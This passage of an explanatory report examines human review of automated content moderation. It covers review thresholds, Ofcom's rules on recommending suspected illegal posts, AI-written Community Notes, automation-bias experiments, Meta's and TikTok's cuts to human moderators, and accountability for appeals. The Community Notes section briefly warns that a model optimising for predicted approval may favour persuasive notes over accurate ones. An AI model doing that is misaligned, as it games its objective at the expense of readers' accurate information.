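| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | Send it to a person |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.49 | Remove it automatically |

Under these assumptions, the platform should send human reviewers every post with an estimated chance of violating the rules between about 5% and 62%. Review is most valuable at 20% rather than 50%, because missing a violation is four times as bad as removing a harmless post.

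Learning to defer goes further. Developers train a model on items that have both a correct label and a reviewer's verdict, so it learns where people do better than the checker. The model replaces the example's 10% error rate with a separate estimate for each kind of item. If the checker is unsure about a post in Amharic but none of the reviewers on duty reads Amharic, sending them the post would only add a delay.

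Platforms can also rank the queue by severity and reach:

Priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected views

A rude post with a 50% probability, a severity of 1 and 1,000 expected views scores 500 (0.5 × 1 × 1,000). A post selling a fake cancer cure, with a 10% probability, a severity of 10 and 5,000 expected views, scores 5,000. Reviewers should see the fake cure first, although the checker is less sure about the rude post. But a formula based on views gives a low score to a threat sent to one person, who may be the only viewer who matters. Threats and similar harms therefore need their own queue.

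Reviewers should also check some items at random, because these rules won't send them a violation that the checker confidently scores as harmless. A 2023 test by the consumer group Which? (2025) and Demos Consulting shows how large this gap might be. They trained neural networks to find warning signs of fraud, such as promises of guaranteed returns, in adverts from Meta's public library. The software flagged 186 of 6,357 adverts. People reviewed 100 of these and found that only 9% were mistakes, and Which? called the system extremely effective at surfacing risky adverts.

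However, people working without the software found at least one warning sign in 43% of a sample of 1,319 adverts. If the same share of all 6,357 adverts had a warning sign, the total would be about 2,730, of which the software correctly flagged around 170, a recall of 6%. The sample may have contained more risky adverts than the full set, and a warning sign doesn't prove fraud. Still, a reviewer who saw only flagged adverts would have had no reason to suspect that the software was missing many others.

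Random review needs relatively few people. Forty reviewers could check 20,000 unflagged items a day. At the middle threshold in the capacity example, they would find only about ten missed violations a day, but about 300 after a month, enough to estimate reasonably well how many violations the checker misses and what those violations have in common.

### Ofcom's rule for suspected illegal content

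On 30 June 2025, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, proposed that platforms should not recommend material with signs that it might be illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed" (*Pushing platforms to go further*, 2025). For these posts, the proposal would reverse the practice of most platforms, which let a post circulate until someone decides against it. As examples of the danger, Ofcom cited livestreamed terrorist attacks and the riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024.

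The proposal covered hate, terrorism, suicide and foreign interference offences. It would have applied to services with a recommender and a medium or high risk of at least one of these. It worked in three steps:

1. Something indicates that a post may be illegal. A checker's flag could be enough.
2. The recommender leaves the post out of users' feeds, although the platform doesn't have to take it down yet.
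3. A review finds the post legal, and the recommender can use it again, or finds it illegal, and the platform removes it.

This changes whom slow review affects. A delay exposes more viewers to harmful posts if posts circulate before review, but if they are held until review, the delay falls on the people who wrote them, including those who broke no law. If a platform flags 50,000 posts a day and reviews them in six hours on average, 12,500 are waiting at any time. If the average rises to two days, 100,000 are waiting, and at the 31% precision of the earlier middle threshold, about 69,000 of those would be lawful.

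For some posts, a short delay is as bad as removal. Open Rights Group gives the example of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where protesters and journalists livestreamed clashes with police that contradicted official accounts. A checker might flag such footage as violent, and the protest could be over by the time a reviewer cleared it. X has agreed to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles them. A 24-hour average might be tolerable if a post stays in people's feeds during review, but it would be a long time to hold back news.

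The lawyer Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, raises a more basic objection to automated detection. Whether a post is illegal often depends on facts outside the platform, which the checker doesn't have. Users therefore can't reasonably predict whether a platform will restrict what they post, and Smith argues that human rights law requires that predictability. Human review would answer only part of this objection, since a reviewer would lack the same facts and also have to guess.

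The consumer group Which? wanted the rule to also cover fraud. It cited the *Financial Times* journalist Martin Wolf, who reported deepfake investment adverts to Meta after 106,627 people had seen them. This case is a strong argument for checking adverts before distribution, at least for fraud, where a delay of a few hours rarely costs a lawful advertiser much.

Ofcom published its final decision on 16 November 2026. It is narrower than the proposal:

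| | June 2025 proposal | November 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whose feeds | All users' | Children's |
| What the recommender leaves out | Posts that may be illegal | Suspected illegal posts |
| How long | Until reviewed | While the platform assesses them |
| Status | Open for consultation | Before Parliament, not in force |

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services "take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds". In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister responsible for online safety, told Parliament that the measures would protect children from suspected illegal content "while it is assessed", which shows that the waiting period was kept.

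Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House does, Ofcom may issue the amended codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later, in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) explains that the codes describe recommended ways for a service to meet its legal duties. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology for a wider range of harms.

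Limiting the rule to children restricts free expression less, since adults can still see a post before it is reviewed, but the platform then has to know which users are children. Ofcom (2026) reported in March that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 were using sites and apps with a minimum age of 13. A child who registered with an adult's birth date could miss the protection unless the platform checks ages another way.

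A post can be "reviewed" or "assessed" without a person looking at it. Ofcom was more specific about livestreams in 2025, when it proposed that human moderators be available at all times to review reports of imminent physical harm and act on them. For recommended posts, a platform might use a slower, more accurate checker for most assessments and moderators for the cases that remain uncertain. That would shorten the wait, but the two checkers could make the same mistakes.

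### Community Notes with AI-written notes

In X's Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note under the post if enough raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. In July 2025, X began letting developers connect AI systems that write notes but can't rate them, so people still decide which notes appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which X staff co-wrote, defends this division on the grounds that software can write quickly while a varied group of people gives the result legitimacy.

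A simple majority vote would let the larger political side choose the notes. X's published formula therefore separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers the viewpoint numbers from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody enters a rater's politics. In the core version of the rule, a note needs at least five ratings and a helpfulness value of at least 0.40 to appear. The full system adds other models and filters.

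Suppose the overall average is 0.20, every rater has a leniency of 0, and 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 while the rest have −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating, viewpoint +1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Predicted rating, viewpoint −1 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average predicted rating | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Helpfulness at least 0.40? | No | Yes |

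Note A has the higher average only because most raters share its viewpoint. Note B appears because both sides find it fairly helpful. The rule measures agreement, not accuracy, so a correct note on a bitterly divisive subject may never reach 0.40.

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note ended up with none displayed. They tested whether AI could write notes that more people would accept. A language model drafted many new versions from a post's existing notes, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, picked the one most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the AI-written note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time.

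This suggests that AI can help with the wording, but the participants were in a study, not rating notes on X. The AI also had human-written notes to work from, which it won't have for a post that nobody has examined. A model that selects text by predicted approval may also choose persuasive notes over accurate ones, which is a version of the problem with tuning a recommender to satisfy its checker.

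AI writers also shift the shortage of human time from writing notes to rating them. If they produced 10,000 notes a day and each needed 50 ratings for a stable result, people would have to supply 500,000 ratings a day. Li and colleagues recognise that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. X could have software discard the weakest drafts first, but people would then have the final say only on the notes that remained.

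### Judging an item and judging the system

The raters decide whether a note appears, using a definition of "helpful" that X sets. If X lowered the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.20, Note A would also appear, even if no rater changed a rating. The people who have the final say on individual items rarely have the final say on the system as well.

Nobody can make the final judgement on every decision the recommender makes. If 100 million people each see 200 posts a day, the recommender makes 20 billion choices a day. If each reviewer checked 500 choices a day, reviewing them all would take 40 million people, and that excludes the candidates ranked too low to show. A reviewer also couldn't say much about a single choice without seeing the rest of the feed.

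Item reviewers also have little control over ranking. A moderator who clears a post makes it eligible for recommendation, but the scoring formula still determines whether anyone sees it. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), showing someone specific content may count as an automated "decision" when it has serious consequences for that person.

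People can realistically judge the system by comparing versions of it. Before a launch, they could see how the new version changes the share of teenagers' feeds that are repetitive, the checker's errors in each language and the time people spend on the app. They could then approve the new version, limit it to some users or send it back. One such decision at TikTok kept about 15 million Americans on a feed without its newer protection against repetition, a larger effect than any moderator could have by reviewing videos.

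Even with this kind of approval, people can review only so many changes. Instagram launches more than ten new models a week, or over 500 a year, which a well-staffed committee could examine. But a model that updates every hour changes 8,760 times a year, too many for people to approve one by one. They would have to approve limits on how the model may change, such as a maximum share of teenagers with highly repetitive feeds, and have software stop the update and alert someone if a test shows that it exceeds them.

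Regulators have begun to ask for judgements at this level. In March 2026, Ofcom told platforms to notify it that they had assessed the risks of significant updates before deploying them. But a notice that an assessment took place is weaker than evidence of what it found. Many of the risk assessments Ofcom had examined gave little detail on how moderation systems worked or how companies tested them, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Some also left gaps in describing how recommenders and detection tools affect risk.

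A dispute in May 2026 showed why the distinction matters. Ofcom had asked large platforms to explain how they would make children's feeds safer. According to the British broadcaster LBC, TikTok and YouTube committed to no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom pointed to its own survey, in which about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 said they had experienced harmful content online, a similar share to before the children's safety duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can't tell from the survey which platform's recommender was responsible, or whether better item checks would have helped. To find out, it would need to compare what children see under different versions of the feed.

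## How well human review works, and what happens when it is cut

A reviewer who overrules a checker may correct its mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Human review therefore improves accuracy only if reviewers can tell which of the checker's verdicts to reject. In experiments, people are often bad at this, especially when the software is better at the task than they are.

### Combining people and AI

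Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement Bradshaw recommended to the Canadian committee.

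The researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

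| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Moderation is mostly a matter of choosing between fixed options, such as leaving a post up or removing it. The result also depends heavily on who is better at the task. In one of the experiments, people used the same interface, with an equally accurate AI, for two quite different jobs:

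| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and probably no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

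Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a job. That finding is exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some that the agents misread. The finding would make sense, though, because a person who repeats the AI's whole task has many chances to make a good answer worse.

### Automation bias

Combinations of people and algorithms disappoint partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with new AI tools, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

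In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network, a task close to moderation. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law, and had to choose the right legal category for each illegal post, such as hate speech or incitement.

A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one category suggested by the AI, with a short reason. The rest saw the AI's arguments for and against several categories, with no recommendation. In both AI groups, the AI's output favoured the right category for one of the two illegal posts and a wrong category for the other.

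| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

A single wrong suggestion misled many people who could probably have found the right answer. The most damaging errors were suggestions of a law closely related to the correct one, while people found it easier to reject a law unrelated to the post. This is a problem for human review because, as a checker improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to become more plausible.

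Showing people arguments for and against had drawbacks too. They took a median of 236 seconds to decide, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion, and didn't write better explanations. They were also no more restrained when the AI favoured an overly broad law. In those cases, 91.7% chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, although this difference could be due to chance.

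These results make it possible to estimate when a reviewer would improve on the AI:

Combined accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Here a is the share of cases that the AI gets right.

| AI alone | Person with one suggestion | Person with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 79% |
| 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% | 81% |

By this estimate, a person who sees one suggestion improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 78% of the time. For a person who sees the arguments for and against, the limit is about 80%. The estimate assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, but they might check it less. The participants were also ordinary users, and the limit is probably higher for trained moderators.

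Reviewers may also accept more errors when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. People who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures. A moderation tool could have the same effect if a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a reason for rejecting it.

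People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in the experiment, and bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. A platform might therefore gain more from choosing reviewers carefully and making it easy for them to disagree than from paying them for each correct answer.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they are doing their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their usual work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Professional moderators would also be doing their own job, so results from ordinary users may overstate how often moderators defer to an automated checker.

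### Time pressure and inconsistent reviewers

Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from following wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI by moving their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

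The experts gave way to wrong advice at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they were in a hurry. Moderators may have much less time than people in experiments. Participants in the German study took more than three minutes over a typical decision, while a moderator who reviews 500 items in a shift has less than one minute for each.

Reviewers also apply the same rules differently. Native speakers who labelled TikTok videos for Saffari and Pierri had a kappa of only 0.54 before discussing their disagreements. Training can change the results too. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

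In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They tended to favour the more powerful party. Advice labelled as coming from AI reduced most of their biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared this advice from real moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows how people respond to good advice that they believe comes from AI. Advice from an ordinary auditing algorithm might help less.

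### Psychological harm

Moderation can also harm the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, described seeing terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Former moderators have sued Facebook over post-traumatic stress disorder.

This is a strong argument for automation. A classifier can remove a known abuse video thousands of times without anyone having to watch it again. Software can also make necessary reviews less distressing, and *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes altering hate speech before moderators read it. If AI takes the clear cases, fewer people would be exposed, but the remaining moderators might be no better off because they may spend more of their day on disturbing material that is hard to judge.

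### Meta's plan for AI review

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. These contractors include Accenture, whose moderators review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Meta said it would introduce each system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. It reported several early results:

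- One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which its review teams had caught before.
- Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- The systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

Some of these tasks suit software. For example, Meta's AI detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person who saw only one of those signs would have had little reason to suspect a takeover.

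Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that experts will still write the policies, train the models and check their performance. People will also make the final decision when users appeal against a disabled account, and decide when to inform the police. Most of these jobs concern the system as a whole, and Meta mentioned only the most serious decisions about individual users.

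By the summer, language models had taken over half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta planned to raise their share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of this change to 2025, before the March announcement.

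*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the higher figure, 90%, to content review in general. The figure refers to review tasks, so it doesn't mean that Meta will dismiss 90% of its moderators. If more posts need review, the company could keep more moderators.

Sources told the *Financial Times* that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's huge investments in AI, but Meta denied this. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including some in the teams that protect users, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Meta also considered shrinking some teams across the company by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). That decision wasn't specifically about moderation.

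### What Meta's error figures leave out

Meta's main evidence is that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta doesn't give the human rates they are based on. If human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, for example, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%. If they find 60% of violations, 10% more would mean 66%.

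Nor do its announcements break the results down by language, and an average can hide a large difference. This example assumes that 90% of decisions concern posts in widely spoken languages:

| Languages | Share of decisions | Human error rate | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Others | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

In the table, which uses invented figures, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, as Meta reports, but 50% more in the less common languages. Meta's real systems may well be better than people in every language, but we can't tell from the published average.

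Several other details would change what the 13% means:

- **The test set.** If Meta chose mainly clear cases, the result wouldn't show how the AI handles satire or quoted abuse.
- **The reviewers.** Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before using them, but doesn't specify whether those were the people the AI outperformed. A contractor with less than a minute per post would be easier to beat.
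- **The severity of mistakes.** Hiding a holiday photograph and deleting a business's account may each count as one mistake.
- **The model.** Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Results for one model may not apply to the other.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. If its error rate is 13% lower but it makes twice as many decisions, mistakes will rise by 74%.

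Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. It calls this figure enforcement precision, but it is a share of all content, not of removals. People produce hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

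Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

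### Accounts from staff and users

Meta's figures are more positive than some of its employees' accounts. In November 2026, staff told the *Guardian* that the AI handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

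The staff described "skeleton teams". In Dupré's account, some teams kept only half or two thirds of their members, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes teams losing half or two thirds. Either way, a team that loses so many people will probably be slower to notice and correct a faulty model.

bdnews24 also relays figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase could reflect more takedowns, more people who know to contact the group, or both. Meta denied that politics affects its enforcement and pointed again to its test results.

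More than 60,000 users signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on accounts with nearly a million followers, which they lost after Meta accused them of fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

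Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the *Times* intervened.

These cases are better evidence about appeals than about the new AI. They don't show that it is worse than people, since Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised, and a newspaper naturally hears from people with grievances. A reviewer who looked only at the material on Rodney's page could have confirmed the ban, but might have learned about the hackers by reading the appeal. Meta has promised that a person will make the final decision in such appeals, which will be harder to do with fewer staff.

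### TikTok's moderators

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company points out that software already does most of its moderation. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them automatically. Elton reports Ouazar's objection that moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

TikTok's figure doesn't resolve that objection. It is the share of removed videos that software removed by itself, and it would still be 97% if the software had wrongly removed millions of them or left millions of harmful ones online. The other 3% of the 188 million is 5.6 million videos in a quarter, or about 62,000 a day. These may include some of the hardest cases, since the software didn't remove them by itself.

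A better test would compare what users see before and after the cuts. TikTok could have human reviewers label random samples of videos from both periods, in each language, and publish the share that broke its rules. If that share and the rate of wrongful removals stayed the same, the moderators' warnings would look exaggerated. Without such a comparison, a high rate of automated removal is consistent with both sides' accounts.

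### What reversed appeals can show

The 30% reversal rate that the European Commission reports for internal appeals doesn't mean that platforms got 30% of all their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they believe the platform has made a mistake.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that settles such cases out of court. The cases that reach these bodies are more unusual still, since most come from people who have already lost an appeal and decided to continue. In this invented example, a platform removes 1,050,000 posts:

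| Stage | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Users appeal to the platform | 15,000 | 25,000 | 38% |
| Platform rejects the appeal | 3,000 | 25,000 | 11% |
| Users go to an outside body | 300 | 250 | 55% |

The platform reverses 12,000 of the 40,000 decisions that users appeal, or 30%. An outside body that judged every case correctly would overturn 55% of the decisions it received. Only 5% of the original removals were wrong, and only 11% of the rejected appeals should have succeeded. All four percentages are accurate, but each would give a very different impression of the platform if reported alone.

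Reversals can also understate the number of mistakes. If the appeal form isn't available in a less common language, people who write in that language may rarely appeal, so the platform could make many mistakes in it and have almost no reversals. A rise in reversals could mean that the checker has become worse, that reviewers have become more generous, or that the appeal button has become easier to find.

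Meta's language models were trained partly on reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise online. That part of the training data includes many mistakes that people contest but few that they accept or never notice.

### When a human check helps

How much a reviewer adds depends on how closely they look. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the checker flagged 14,450 posts out of a million, 4,500 of them correctly. This table compares three ways of handling those flags:

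| Human review | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Reviewers approve 95% of flags, right or wrong | 4,275 | 9,453 | 31% |
| Reviewers judge 90% of flags correctly | 4,050 | 995 | 80% |

The inattentive reviewers, each checking 500 posts a day, would need 29 working days to check the flags and would not improve precision. The platform could still truthfully claim that a person had approved every removal. The careful reviewers would save almost 9,000 harmless posts but would also leave up 450 violations that the checker had correctly flagged.

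Careful review should help a great deal with hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that software working alone on tweets would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate, whatever the language. Of the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate, an average of 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but didn't target a protected group.

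The researchers then simulated a system in which software chose tweets for people to review. For German, about 1,000 moderators would have prevented most exposure to hateful tweets. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. The staffing that platforms report was too low to achieve high rates of moderation, but hiring enough people would have cost less than the maximum fines regulators can impose. Fewer moderators would be needed if the model were better at distinguishing hatred from mere rudeness.

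People can also divide the work with the software instead of repeating it. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2022), participants wrote rules for when to trust a moderation model, so they didn't have to review each comment. A rule might let the model remove explicit threats but send comments that quote a slur to a person. The experiment showed that such rules could improve the model's results.

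If Meta's AI does make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers, having those reviewers recheck every decision would add delay and could make decisions worse on average. The reviewers would be more useful in the languages where the AI is weakest, and in appeals, where users can supply facts the AI didn't have.

Meta would also still need people to check how well the AI works. Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions and tests them against its most experienced reviewers. As it sends fewer posts to people, it will have fewer new human decisions to train and test the models with, unless it pays people to label posts the AI has already handled.

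## Who answers for the final decision

One argument for having a human make the final decision is that people judge content better than software does. Another is that somebody has to answer for the decision, even if software judges better.

Bradshaw gave the Canadian committee the first reason for human review when she said that so many of the decisions were nuanced. The strength of that reason depends on measured error rates, and it weakens wherever a checker makes fewer mistakes than the people who review its work. The second reason applies however accurate the checker is, because even a very good one will treat some people unfairly, and they need someone to complain to. It will also apply a rule that somebody chose.

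### What it takes to be answerable

Someone who answers for a decision can give reasons for it, face a challenge to it, suffer a penalty if it was indefensible and change the rule if the rule was at fault. Moderators and checkers can do only some of this:

| | Give reasons | Face a challenge | Suffer a penalty | Change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Yes, but perhaps not the real ones | Only by scoring the post again | No | No |
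| Contract moderator | For one post | Through an appeal | Yes | No |
| Executive in charge of the recommender | For the rules, thresholds and design | From the board, regulators and courts | Yes | Yes |

The moderator appears to make the final decision but can't change the rule behind it. The need to hold someone accountable is therefore a weak reason to have a person approve every post, and a much better reason to identify who wrote the policy, set the thresholds and approved the latest version of the recommender.

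Someone also needs the authority to set a standard when people disagree about it. Suppose one checker limits sad videos to 20% of a teenager's feed and another limits them to 40%, and both enforce their limits perfectly. An accuracy test can't show which limit is right, because it only measures how well each checker enforces its own limit. Choosing a limit means weighing teenagers' well-being against their freedom to watch what they like, and those who lose out can reasonably ask who had the right to choose.

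A language model might propose a better limit than a committee would, but someone would have to adopt it before it took effect, and that person would have to defend it. An elected legislature has a stronger claim to set such a limit than a company whose users never voted for its executives, although a legislature may restrict speech it dislikes.

### Rubber stamps and scapegoats

When a reviewer lacks time or power, a decision looks accountable but isn't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give false reassurance about flawed algorithms. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight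 works, and submit both to public review.

The same problem can arise on a platform whose reviewers approve almost every flag. This is a reason to test human review, not necessarily to abandon it. A platform could secretly add 200 flags that it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue. If they reject 180, the review is useful, but if they reject only ten, the platform shouldn't call the results human decisions.

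Reviewers may also take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. Elish's cases include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

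A checker might score a violent video as probably harmless, a moderator with 40 seconds to decide might clear it, and the recommender might then show it to ten million people. The moderator made a mistake, but other people chose the time limit, the threshold and a scoring formula that rewards long views. If the company dismisses the moderator and changes nothing else, nobody has answered for those choices. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. The moderator would answer for carelessness, and the executives for the workload and for how far an unchecked video can spread.

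### What individual cases can't show

Reviewing cases one at a time can also leave a faulty system in place, even if the reviewers get every case right. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the debate focuses too much on individual posts, as if each were a court case, and that the more important choices come earlier, when a company designs its rules, detection tools and ranking. Douek proposes regulating those choices, for example by requiring companies to publish annual moderation plans and to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with competing business interests.

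Suppose a checker wrongly removes 1% of a million harmless posts in French (10,000 posts) and 4% of 50,000 in Amharic (2,000 posts). If users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals in each language and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they restore 500 French posts and 100 Amharic ones. Most of the successful appeals are in French, and reviewers can't tell from any single case that the error rate is four times as high in Amharic. Somebody has to count the cases in each language and compare them with the number of posts.

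But supervising the system isn't enough for the people it has already harmed. A lower error rate wouldn't have returned the accounts Athenia Rodney lost to hackers. Appeals give such people a remedy, and they can also reveal a wider fault. After the Oversight Board ruled on one breast cancer post, for instance, Instagram improved how it reads text in images. Douek's argument is therefore a good reason to collect and analyse appeals, but not to abolish them.

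### When the machine is fairer

A right to a human decision may sometimes lead to worse decisions. Suppose software wrongly rejects 5% of justified appeals and human reviewers wrongly reject 12%. Out of 10,000 justified appeals, the software would wrongly reject 500 and the reviewers 1,200, so insisting on human reviewers would lead to 700 more wrong rejections.

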